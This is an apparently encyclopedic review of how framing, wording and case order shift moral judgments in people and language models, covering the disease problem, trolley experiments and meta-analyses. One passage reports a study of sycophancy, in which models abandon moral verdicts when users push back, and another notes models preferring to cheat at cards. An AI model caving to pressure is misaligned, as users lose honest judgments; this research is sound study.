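# Framing, Wording and Order Effects on the Moral Judgments of Language Models and of People

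## What the effects are and how they are measured

A framing effect on moral judgment is a change in verdict caused by how a case is presented, when nothing relevant to the right answer has changed. Psychologists have studied such effects in people since the early 1980s, usually by giving two groups different descriptions of the same dilemma. More recently, computer scientists have run similar experiments on large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly because people now ask them moral and personal questions. Framing changes the verdicts of both people and models. Whether the effect is larger in models is still an open question, and *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) treats it as one.

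In a typical case from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models a post from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong. The poster's girlfriend, who suffers debilitating anxiety after caffeine, had asked for a cup of Earl Grey. The poster asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. Three models answered that no one was at fault, and one blamed the girlfriend. The researchers then kept the events the same but replaced the poster's closing question, which asked whether it was wrong to question her decision, with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here." Three of the four models now blamed the poster.

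The models may not have made a mistake. The edit changed the poster's attitude to the events but not the events themselves, and someone who thinks self-doubt counts in a person's favour could defend both verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva class this edit as one that adds information, so a new verdict might be a sensible response to it. The change in verdict is a framing effect only if the poster's confidence has no bearing on who was at fault.

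### Case, presentation and surroundings

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 109 published articles on people. They define a framing effect as one that comes either from how someone presents the options or from the circumstances of the person judging, such as a bad smell in the room or cleaning products nearby. Changing the number of workers on a trolley track from five to fifteen doesn't count, because it changes the facts of the case and a different verdict is no surprise. They pooled only studies of presentation that describe the same outcomes as gains or as losses.

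Experimenters vary several aspects of presentation separately. A wording effect is a change in verdict caused by describing the same thing in different words. Its best-known form is valence framing, in which one outcome is described either as a gain (lives saved) or as a loss (lives lost). In the classic experiment, 72% of people favoured a disease-control programme when it was described in terms of lives saved, and 22% favoured the same programme when it was described in terms of lives lost. A case-order effect is a change in the verdict on one case caused by which case came before it. An option-order effect is a change in choice caused by which answer is listed first, and a label effect is a change in choice caused by what the answers are called, such as "Case 1" or "(A)".

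The judge's surroundings are harder to reproduce for a language model, because everything around a question reaches the model as text or images in the same input. An experimenter who wants the counterpart of a bad smell, for example, has to describe one in writing. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short pleasant, neutral or unpleasant stories and pictures near moral questions. Text or images like these, which have no bearing on the answer, are called distractors in this literature. For a model, then, surroundings and presentation differ only in what the added text is about.

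All of these experiments assume a principle of invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions of a case should get the same verdict. If a way of judging approves an act under one description and condemns it under an equivalent one, at least one of the verdicts is wrong, even if nobody can tell which. A way of judging that does this often is unreliable. McDonald and colleagues use this reasoning against moral intuitionism, the philosophical view that some moral judgments need no support from argument. They accept that how much unreliability is too much depends on the stakes.

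Whether two wordings are "equivalent" is open to dispute. Critics reply that word choice carries information, since a speaker who mentions survivors may be hinting at something that a speaker who counts the dead is not. Researchers would have to check this for each frame. A deeper difficulty is that deciding what is morally irrelevant requires a moral judgment. Shaw and colleagues excluded stories about events such as a death in the family, because a bereaved person might have an excuse for neglecting ordinary duties. That choice is sensible, but it rests on a moral view of grief and duty. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 rewritten posts, and both found the core conflict intact in every one, but the researchers caution that retelling a story in the third person can change how deliberate an act seems. Philosophers have also long disputed whether "he killed her" and "he let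 her die" describe morally different acts.

The difficulty is much greater for some manipulations than for others. Hardly anyone thinks that the letter in front of an option bears on whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver. It is more debatable whether a change of narrator bears on the moral judgment, and still more debatable whether the poster's protest of innocence does.

### Getting a verdict out of a model

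A person gives a verdict by ticking a box, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the experimenter has to convert those probabilities into a verdict.

One way is to read the probabilities directly. Shaw and colleagues ask a model to answer "A" or "B", add up the probabilities of all tokens that amount to the same letter (with or without a leading space, for instance), ask again with the options swapped, and average. If $p(a_f)$ is the probability of the action that follows a moral rule and $p(a_v)$ that of the action that violates it, their score is

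$$\frac{p(a_f)}{p(a_f)+p(a_v)}.$$

This score captures small changes, such as a fall from 0.81 to 0.74, even when the most likely answer stays the same. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) instead has the model continue an unfinished sentence, with no answer options. One such sentence begins with mocking a crying child and stops at "is morally". The score is the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones, and it means little if the model was unlikely to continue with an evaluative word. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, only 2 to 16% of the probability fell on evaluative words when the sentence stopped at a bare "is". Adding two fixed introductory sentences raised that to between 31 and 63%, but also introduced some framing into the measurement itself.

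Many companies do not release token probabilities, so experimenters have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature 1 the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At temperature 0 it should always choose the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two replies was better, ten times for each of 50 prompts, at temperature 0 and with identical inputs. The test did not involve moral questions. On ten of the prompts, the model's verdicts were not unanimous.

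Experiments also differ in answer format. Forced choice makes the model pick from a list, often by replying with a single number or letter. Free text lets the model answer in its own words, which is closer to how people use chatbots, but someone must then classify the reply. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort free-form replies into five verdicts, the two agreed on about two thirds of them. They agreed on 89% when judging only whether the reply blamed the narrator. Classifying the replies therefore adds measurement error to free-text experiments.

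The elicitation protocol (the instructions, the answer format, and whether reasons come before or after the verdict) can change which models seem most likely to change their verdicts. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how often eleven recent models abandon a moral verdict when a user pushes back. They recorded the new verdict in three formats: a free reply that ends in a fixed verdict line, a yes/no question, and a choice between lettered options. When the user stated an opposing opinion, the models ranked in much the same order under all three formats, with average correlations of 0.78 to 0.93. When the user disputed the answer without stating a view, the correlations fell to 0.30 to 0.63.

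### MoralChoice and r/AmItheAsshole

Many experiments on models draw their dilemmas from one of two sources. One is MoralChoice, which *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced to survey 28 language models of that time. Each item has a short context and two possible actions. In 687 clear scenarios, one action is plainly better by majority vote of three annotators. In one of these, a card player can deal fairly or take better cards from the bottom of the deck, yet at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred to cheat. In 680 ambiguous scenarios, there are reasons against both actions, as when a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. Language models wrote most of the items, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The set has been public for years, so current models may well have been trained on it.

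The lasting contribution was a way to average over presentation. Scherrer and colleagues put every scenario in six question forms: three templates, each with the two actions in both orders. One template labels the actions A and B, another has the model repeat the action it prefers, and the last has it compare them. They cleared the model's context before each question, sampled at temperature 1, and took ten answers per form for ambiguous scenarios and five for clear ones, which makes 60 or 30 answers per scenario from each model. The estimated probability of action $a$ is the plain average,

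$$\hat p(a)=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\text{answer } m \text{ to form } z \text{ chooses } a],$$

where $M$ is the number of answers per form. Equal weights are a decision of the analyst, since nobody knows how often real users would phrase a question in each way. Another decision is easy to miss: where a model gave no valid answer at all to a form, the researchers entered 0.5, so a refusal looks like indecision.

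A model that averages 0.5 may split evenly on every question form, or it may always choose one action in three of the forms and always choose the other action in the rest. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also report the average uncertainty within a form and a consistency score that compares each form's answers with the overall average. Both scores are 1 for the model that splits evenly and 0 for the model whose answer depends on the wording. In their data, some small OpenAI models came close to the second pattern even on the clear scenarios.

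The order of the options still affects newer models. On the ambiguous half of MoralChoice, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that swapping the two options flipped its base model's verdict in 14.3% of pairs. Experimenters testing something else, such as the effect of a distractor, have good reason to present both orders and average the results, so that they do not mistake an effect of answer position for an effect of the story.

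The other source is r/AmItheAsshole itself. Its posts are long, are written by one party to the conflict, and don't offer two actions to choose between. Readers reply with one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | Stands for | Who is to blame | Narrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | the narrator | implicated |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | the other party | cleared |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | both | implicated |
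| NAH | No Assholes Here | no one | cleared |
| INFO | More information needed | no verdict | open |

The last column follows van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who group the verdicts this way because some changes matter more than others. A change from NTA to NAH clears the other party, but the narrator is still not at fault. A change from NAH to YTA, as in the tea story, reverses the answer to the narrator's question of whether they were at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, a period they chose to reduce the chance that the models had seen the posts in training.

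### Flips, shifts and noise

Suppose an experimenter gives a model 100 cases, each in two versions. Under the second version, 12 verdicts change from "wrong" to "acceptable" and 12 change the other way. The flip rate, the share of cases whose verdict changes in either direction, is 24%, but the net shift, the change in the overall share of one verdict, is zero. The flip rate matters to a user with one dilemma, while the net shift shows whether the new wording makes the model harsher.

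A flip rate also has to be compared with the noise floor, which is how often a model changes its verdict when asked exactly the same question again. If a model answers "wrong" with probability $p$ each time, two independent answers to the same question differ with probability $2p(1-p)$. At $p=0.86$ that is 24%, with about as many changes in one direction as in the other. The example above could therefore come from a model whose answers don't depend on the wording.

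The noise floor, or how often a model's answer changes when the same prompt is repeated, varies considerably between models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found rates of 4 to 13% across their four models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that answers to repeated identical prompts agreed 97.5% and 98.8% of the time for two Claude models, but 85.6% for a third model, Luna. About one in seven of Luna's answers changed between runs, but its average stance over the items moved by only 0.001 because the changes nearly cancelled out.

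Because of this cancelling, a net shift has a much lower floor than a flip rate if the experimenter takes enough samples. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, repeated every unaltered question and found that the choice rate drifted by only 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points across three benchmarks. For each item, Huang and Zhang replay the same conversation without the user's pushback and subtract the flip rate of that control from the flip rate with the pushback.

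They also show that a flip rate depends heavily on the choice of cases, so a benchmark full of easy cases will make any model look steady. In ten of their models, a mildly worded opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on items where the model's own repeated answers were already split than on easy items, where all 21 answers had agreed.

To compare experiments that use different scales, psychologists turn results into Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in units of the spread within the groups. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Where the outcome is a choice between two answers there is no average rating to compare, and a standard conversion starts from the odds ratio instead:

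$$d=\ln(\text{odds ratio})\times\frac{\sqrt3}{\pi}.$$

Converting an odds ratio to $d$ assumes that each yes or no reflects an underlying leaning of varying strength, and that these leanings follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose standard deviation is $\pi/\sqrt3$ times its scale. The logarithm of the odds ratio is the distance between the two groups on that scale, and dividing it by $\pi/\sqrt3$ gives the distance in standard deviations. If 50% approve under one wording and 60% under another, the odds are 1 and 1.5, the odds ratio is 1.5, and $d$ is 0.22. A rise from 85% to 95% is also ten points, but $d$ is 0.67, because the same rise near the ceiling takes a larger shift in the underlying leanings. The odds ratio breaks down when approval is exactly 0% or 100%, and models, unlike crowds of people, quite often answer the same way every time. Blandfort and colleagues deal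 with this by adding 0.5 to each count.

### Who counts as a subject

Experiments on people use two designs. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version and the experimenter compares groups. In a within-subjects design, each person judges both versions and the experimenter compares their two judgments. Between-subjects designs are much more common, with 86 studies in McDonald and colleagues' collection against 19 within-subjects ones.

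A between-subjects experiment can measure the net shift in verdicts but not the flip rate, the share of people whose verdict depends on the wording, because each participant gives only one verdict. If one group approves at 60% and the other at 50%, the flip rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. McDonald and colleagues criticise Demaree-Cotton's earlier meta-analysis (2016) for treating the difference between groups as the share of people whose judgment the frame had changed. A within-subjects experiment can count flips directly, but participants may remember their first answer and try to be consistent with it.

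Between-subjects and within-subjects designs do not give comparable values of $d$. Between-subjects studies divide the shift by the standard deviation of people's answers. Within-subjects studies usually divide it by the standard deviation of the changes in individual people's answers, which is smaller when people who are strict about one version are also strict about the other. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.875, the second divisor is half the first, and the same shift gives twice the $d$.

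Testing a model on each version in a fresh session combines features of within-subjects and between-subjects experiments. The same model judges both versions, as in a within-subjects experiment, so the experimenter can count the cases in which its judgment flips. But it has no memory of the other version, as in a between-subjects experiment, so it cannot notice the manipulation or try to be consistent. The model has something like a participant's memory only in tests of case order, where both cases must appear in one conversation.

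The spread used to calculate $d$ also means something different for models. Among people, it reflects differences between individuals. Across a model's repeated answers, it reflects the temperature setting and nearly vanishes at temperature 0, which would turn a trivial shift into a very large $d$. Calculating $d$ from choice shares avoids the worst of this problem, but 100 answers from one model still describe only that model. More repeats give a more precise estimate of the model's answer probabilities on that prompt, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how it would answer a different wording.

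## Lives saved or lives lost: the disease problem

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the experiment that produced the 72% and 22% quoted earlier. Researchers have since given it to students, online volunteers, professional philosophers and chatbots. Participants read that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease that will probably kill 600 people, and that they should treat the scientists' estimates as exact. One group chose between programmes A and B, and a separate group chose between C and D.

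| Programme | Wording | What happens | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lives saved | "200 people will be saved" | 72% |
| B | lives saved | one-third chance of saving all 600, two-thirds chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| C | lives lost | "400 people will die" | 22% |
| D | lives lost | one-third chance that nobody dies, two-thirds chance that all 600 die | 78% |

If 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die, so A and C are the same programme. Saving all 600 means that nobody dies and saving nobody means that 600 die, so B and D are the same gamble. The gamble also costs as many lives on average as the certain programme does:

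$$\tfrac13\times 0+\tfrac23\times 600=400\ \text{deaths}.$$

Expected deaths therefore give no reason to prefer either program. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives should take A and C, and someone who wants a chance of saving everybody should take B and D. Most people instead avoided the gamble when they read about survivors and took it when they read about deaths. Using the conversion for choices between two answers, the difference between the two wordings is a Cohen's d of about 1.2, which is very large by the usual standards.

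The arithmetic assumes that "200 people will be saved" means exactly 200, but the sentence doesn't mention the other 400. If a reader takes it to mean "at least 200", and "400 people will die" to mean "at least 400", then A is at least as good as the gamble and C is at least as bad, so choosing A in one version and D in the other is consistent. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) cites experiments by the psychologist David Mandel, from 2014 and 2015, in which the effect largely disappeared once he accounted for how people read the numbers. If Mandel is right, much of the 1981 gap comes from ordinary English usage rather than moral inconsistency.

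### The pooled experiments

McDonald and colleagues examined whether the effect extends to moral judgments in general. They searched three databases, found 3,613 articles and narrowed them to 109, which contained 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Two team members had to agree on each screening decision. Both descriptions of a scenario had to have the same expected value, and the topic had to come from a list that included killing, theft, price gouging, disloyalty and incest. The team excluded decisions that affect only the person making them, such as a patient's choice about their own surgery, but included choices made on behalf of someone else.

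McDonald and colleagues also excluded studies that ask for a choice or a preference instead of a moral judgment. The disease problem is a doubtful case under this rule, because it asks which programme the reader would favour, and a person can favour one without thinking the other wrong. They included it anyway, presumably because other people's lives depend on the choice.

Experiments that compared separate groups had a pooled effect of $d=0.50$ (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), which is roughly the difference between 50% and 71% approval and less than half the size of the 1981 result. Experiments in which the same people judged both versions had a pooled effect of 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89), but the two figures aren't on the same scale, as the previous section explained.

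The results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. McDonald and colleagues estimated the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about 95% lie between −0.1 and 1.1, so an experimenter with a new scenario might find almost no effect or one close to the 1981 gap.

The researchers looked for features that might explain this variation and found little. Scenarios with lives at stake gave 0.51 and scenarios without gave 0.43, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference between students (0.52) and other people (0.46) could also be chance, and online and in-person experiments gave almost identical results. Only the choice of scenario made a statistically significant difference. The original disease problem gave 0.55 and everything else gave 0.46, while versions with a different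 catastrophe or a different number of lives gave about the same result as the original.

The collection is also narrow. By their counts, 116 of the 243 effect sizes came from the original problem and 91 from modified versions, so about 85% of the evidence on "moral judgments" concerns one problem and its close relatives. The other 36 effect sizes would have to average about 0.28 to bring the figure for everything but the original down to 0.46, though this calculation is crude because a meta-analysis gives precise studies more weight. The pooled figure therefore probably overstates how much valence framing matters for moral questions very different from the disease problem.

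Publication bias is another reason to expect a smaller effect. Small experiments give noisy estimates, so some should land well above the average and others well below it. But McDonald and colleagues found few small experiments with weak effects, and a cluster of results just past the threshold for statistical significance. They suspect that journals rejected weak results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until the results were significant. They corrected for this with trim-and-fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the spread of results is symmetrical. It added 93 studies, and the pooled effect fell to 0.22 (0.16 to 0.28).

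Trim-and-fill treats all the asymmetry as a sign of missing studies. If small experiments found larger effects for some other reason, such as more striking wording, the procedure corrects too much. McDonald and colleagues settle on a range of about a quarter to a half of a standard deviation for the effect, which seems fair.

### How many people does the frame move?

Researchers disagree about whether an effect of that size makes moral judgment unreliable. In a 2016 meta-analysis, the philosopher Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded that moral intuitions are fairly reliable. According to McDonald and colleagues, she found that the share of people giving a particular verdict differed by about 20 percentage points between the two frames, and inferred that about 80% of people's intuitions don't change with the frame.

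McDonald and colleagues object that her collection missed many published studies, and that the inference fails in any case, since separate groups don't reveal the flip rate. Let $p_G$ and $p_L$ be the shares who choose the certain option under gain and loss wording, and let $b$ be the share who would choose it under both. Then

$$\text{flip rate}=p_G+p_L-2b.$$

Only $b$ is unknown. In the 1981 experiment it could be anything from 0 to 22%, so the flip rate could be anything from 50% to 94%. Where the groups differ by 20 points, at least 20% of people must flip, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the maximum share who could be unmoved.

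Her figure would be right if loss wording never made anyone switch from the gamble to the safe option. That assumption may be reasonable, but it needs a within-subjects test. McDonald and colleagues also object that a single average hides differences between people. An average shift of 20 points could come from a minority who always follow the wording and a majority who never do.

Their own correction supports her on the size of the effect, though. A $d$ of 0.22 is about the difference between 50% and 60%, which by her method would leave 90% of people unmoved. Their argument about inference is a better objection to her view.

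Flips are evidence of unreliable judgment only if the two verdicts conflict. The two disease programmes have equal expected deaths, so a participant who thinks them equally good can let the wording break the tie, picking A in one version and D in the other, without holding any false moral belief. The argument from unreliability is stronger when participants judge an act right or wrong, but most of the pooled evidence doesn't come from such judgments.

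### The same choice put to models

Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, gave the original problem to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. In the first tests, all three chose one programme when the wording described survivors and the other when it described deaths. When Talboy and Fuller retested Bard in August 2023, five months after its first test, it chose consistently. A handful of recorded answers is too few to distinguish a framing effect from random variation. The problem also appears in many textbooks and articles, so a model may have learned the usual human answers along with the question.

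In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) used four new stories: a disease outbreak close to the original, a reserve fund of $600,000, a storm that threatens 600 units of municipal equipment, and a wildfire that threatens 600 hectares of forest. In each story, the certain option saves a third and the gamble saves everything or nothing. Each model answered the gain and loss wordings of every story 30 times each, in fresh conversations, with the two options in random order.

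The table shows the percentage of answers that chose the certain option and the gap in percentage points. The last column shows the gap when the model could first open up to four information cards about the options.

| Model | Gain wording | Loss wording | Gap | Gap with up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 10 |
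| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 66 |
| People, 1981 (disease problem only) | 72 | 22 | 50 | – |

Every model shifted in the same direction as people, and four of the six shifted further than people did in 1981. Under the gain wording, more than a quarter of people gambled, while the models almost always chose the safe option. Almost all of the variation in the models' answers therefore came from the loss wording.

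The exact size of these gaps shouldn't carry much weight. When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original stories without changing the frame, the gap with no cards differed between versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. All six models were also more than a year old when tested, and they answered without reasoning first.

The cards may not have made the models less sensitive to the wording, even though the gap shrank for most of them. The cards gave details such as cost, timing and the worst case, most of which counted against the gamble. These details discourage a model that leans towards gambling under loss wording, so its gap shrinks even if it is as sensitive to the wording as before. The conversation also took a different form with the cards.

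For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the version that describes the outbreak by its deaths. GPT-4.1 chose the certain option in 73% of runs of that version and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other version. This version is the closest to the famous text and the only one that mentions people dying. Either fact might explain the result, but one story isn't enough to tell which.

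Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four stories to 198 students. Among decisions that students made after opening at most one card, 69% favoured the certain option in the gain stories and 49% in the loss stories. But every student saw the outbreak and fund stories first, worded as gains, and then the storm and wildfire stories, worded as losses. The 19-point difference may therefore reflect topic and order as well as wording, so it is weak evidence on whether models or people are more sensitive to wording.

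### Recognising the experiment

The new stories kept the figures 600 and one-third, so a model might still have recognised the pattern. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested this possibility on gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. Half the prompts named the psychology experiment and half presented the task as routine. Bose also compared the textbook disease problem with an invented story about a logistics failure.

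When the prompt didn't name the experiment, the model chose the certain option almost every time under both wordings, and the gap was 2 points for either story. When the prompt named it, the gap rose to 62 points on the disease problem, with the certain option falling from 99% to 38%, and the gap on the invented story rose to 79 points. A model that had only memorised the 1981 percentages should have shown a larger gap on the original problem than on the invented story. Bose points out that the model may still have learned a more general script, in which subjects in framing experiments are supposed to switch, and may follow it more freely when it has no specific answer to recall.

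When the prompt named the experiment, Bose also reversed the effect by adding a sentence that described the model as sceptical, independent-minded and comfortable with disagreement. The gap became −32 points on the disease problem and −46 on the invented story, and the model now preferred the gamble when the wording was about gains. Bose tested only one model on framing, with one story of each kind, so the larger gap on the invented story may be due to that particular story.

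Still, the near-zero gap without a label contrasts with the results of Chandramouli and Gernand, whose six models shifted by 27 points or more without being told what the experiment was. One plausible reason is that gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between money gambles and found a sharp divide between reasoning and conversational models. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were highly sensitive to whether the gambles involved gains or losses, while reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not. People were closer to the reasoning models.

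That last finding seems to contradict the 1981 experiment, but Ge and colleagues were probably measuring something else. By their formula, a model is perfectly consistent if it picks one gamble for gains and the other for losses. This makes sense if the sums change sign, so that a chance of winning $100 becomes a chance of losing it, because someone who picks the higher average payoff should then switch. In the disease problem only the description of the outcomes changes, so a consistent person shouldn't switch. The gambles also didn't involve lives. The comparison is good evidence that reasoning models handle risk differently from conversational ones, but weaker evidence about how any of them would treat 200 survivors and 400 deaths.

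### Wording the odds in a request for advice

Some gain or loss wordings still change reasoning models' answers. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios in which someone is considering a consequential step, such as a medical treatment, an investment or a legal claim. They stated the odds as either the chance of success or the chance of not succeeding, and asked seven models to answer yes, no or uncertain. The wording changed the answer in 32.4% of cases. The rate was 33.4% for GPT-5 and 32.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study. Qwen3-VL-235B had the lowest rate, 21.6%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 22.8%.

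Only 42 of the 6,644 comparisons, or 0.63%, switched between yes and no. Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain". Whether 32.4% or 0.63% is the more relevant figure depends on how a user treats an "uncertain" answer. The wording matters to a patient who takes it as a reason to wait. Zhang and colleagues also ran three of the models repeatedly and found that answers differed substantially more often between the two wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording, so random variation doesn't explain the effect.

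When the wording changed the advice, loss wording usually made the model less willing to recommend a risky step, whereas in the disease problem it makes models and people more willing to gamble. The advice went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording in 1,301 cases, and from "yes" to "uncertain" in another 681. Together these make up 92% of all the changes.

The two results are compatible because loss wording makes a different option look worse in each case. In the disease problem, it makes the certain option sound terrible, since 400 people will die, while the gamble offers a chance of avoiding those deaths. In the advice scenarios, only the proposed step has stated odds, so loss wording makes that step look worse and doesn't change the alternative. Loss wording therefore doesn't make a model more or less willing to take risks in general. GPT-4o-mini had both the highest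 rate of changed advice, at 63.3%, and the 60-point gap towards gambling in Chandramouli and Gernand's stories.

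## The order of cases: trolley problems put to philosophers

In a case-order experiment, every participant reads the same cases in the same words, and only the order varies. The best-known experiments use the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the Push case, also called the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the trolley's path, which kills him.

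Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people accept flipping the switch and reject the push. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 65% of participants judged the sacrifice appropriate in Switch and 27% in Push, before they read any counterarguments from a model.

In 1996, Petrinovich and O'Neill published one of the earliest experiments on how the order of trolley cases affects people's judgments. Several later experiments found that people rate flipping the switch as less permissible just after judging Push than when they judge Switch first. *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?* calls this the Switch effect.

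### The 2012 experiment

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked whether training in philosophy protects people from order effects. They gave pairs of cases in varying order to professional philosophers, academics in other fields and people outside universities. Participants rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad. The table shows the percentage who gave Switch and Push the same rating.

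| Group | Switch first | Push first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53 | 68 |
| Academics in other fields | 55 | 71 |
| Philosophers | 54 | 73 |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics | 50 | 75 |

People rate the two cases the same more often when Push comes first, because their verdict on Switch is less stable. People who start with Push call it bad, and many then call flipping the switch equally bad. Those who start with Switch tend to call it acceptable, but they don't then approve of Push.

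The differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that order affects philosophers less than other people. The 19-point gap among philosophers is a net shift, so the answers of more than 19% of them could depend on the order.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman also tested pairs of cases about moral luck and about the difference between acting and not acting. In the moral luck pair, a drunk driver hits either a tree or a girl. In the other, someone either snatches a drowning person's life vest or fails to offer his own. Order affected judgments of these cases too, by about as much for philosophers as for non-philosophers.

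### From verdicts to principles

Philosophers often explain the difference between Switch and Push with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good outcome than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving the five. In Switch, the five would survive even if the side track were empty, so the one person's death is a side effect.

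At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants whether using one person's death as a means of saving several people is better than, worse than or the same as saving several people with one death as a side effect. Answering "worse" endorses the doctrine of double effect. Schwitzgebel reported in a blog post, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), that 62% of philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first.

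The gap was larger when the order of the moral-luck cases pushed in the same direction. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to judge the cases differently, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among ethics PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. By that point in the questionnaire, every philosopher had read the same cases.

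Schwitzgebel concludes that many philosophers choose principles after the fact to justify verdicts that the order of the cases had influenced. One commenter on the post objected that looking for the principle behind one's verdicts is a respectable way to do ethics. That seems right, but even someone who does this carefully will arrive at a different principle if the order changes the verdicts.

Even in 2012, the order of the cases did not affect endorsement of every principle. Among philosophers, it changed endorsement of a principle about moral luck but not of one about acting and not acting. Among non-philosophers, it changed endorsement only of the one about acting and not acting.

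### The 2015 experiment

Three years later, in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to eliminate the order effect. They emailed members of philosophy and other departments in the United States, leaving out the departments they had contacted before. They kept the answers of 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects.

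Each participant rated Switch and one other case, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) through 4 (neither good nor bad) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The other case was Push for half of them and Drop for the rest. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor and drops one person into the trolley's path. The victim's body is the means of saving the five in both Push and Drop, but in Drop nobody touches him. The table gives the average ratings for philosophers and non-philosophers together.

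| Case | Rated first | Rated second | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Ratings of Switch moved by a full point and crossed the middle of the scale. On average, participants thought flipping the switch was mildly good if they judged it first and neutral to slightly bad if they had just judged Push or Drop.

Order also changed the ratings of the other two cases. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) gives a common description of the effect, arguing that order changes only the verdicts on acts that people normally accept, and only when an act they reject comes immediately before. Most people reject Push, but respondents still rated it slightly better after Switch. The shift is small enough that an experiment with far fewer than the 700 or so people who rated Push could easily have missed it. So order seems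 to affect both Switch and Push, but Switch more.

Participants gave Push and Switch the same rating 24% of the time when Switch came first and 45% when it came second. The figures for Drop and Switch were 46% and 70%. Both gaps convert to a Cohen's d of about 0.5, similar to the pooled effect of valence framing in McDonald and colleagues' collection. The order effect was about the same size for philosophers as for the other academics. It was slightly smaller among philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance.

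#### Lives saved and lives lost

Next, each participant chose between programmes in two problems modelled on the 1981 disease problem. One involved a disease expected to kill 800 people and the other a nuclear meltdown expected to kill 600. Everyone read one problem described in terms of survivors and the other in terms of deaths. The table shows the percentage who chose the gamble in whichever problem came first.

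| Group | Deaths wording | Survivors wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79 | 32 | 47 |
| Other academics | 83 | 43 | 40 |

These gaps correspond to a Cohen's d of about 1.1 for philosophers and 1.0 for the others. Both are close to the 1981 result and about twice the pooled average. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

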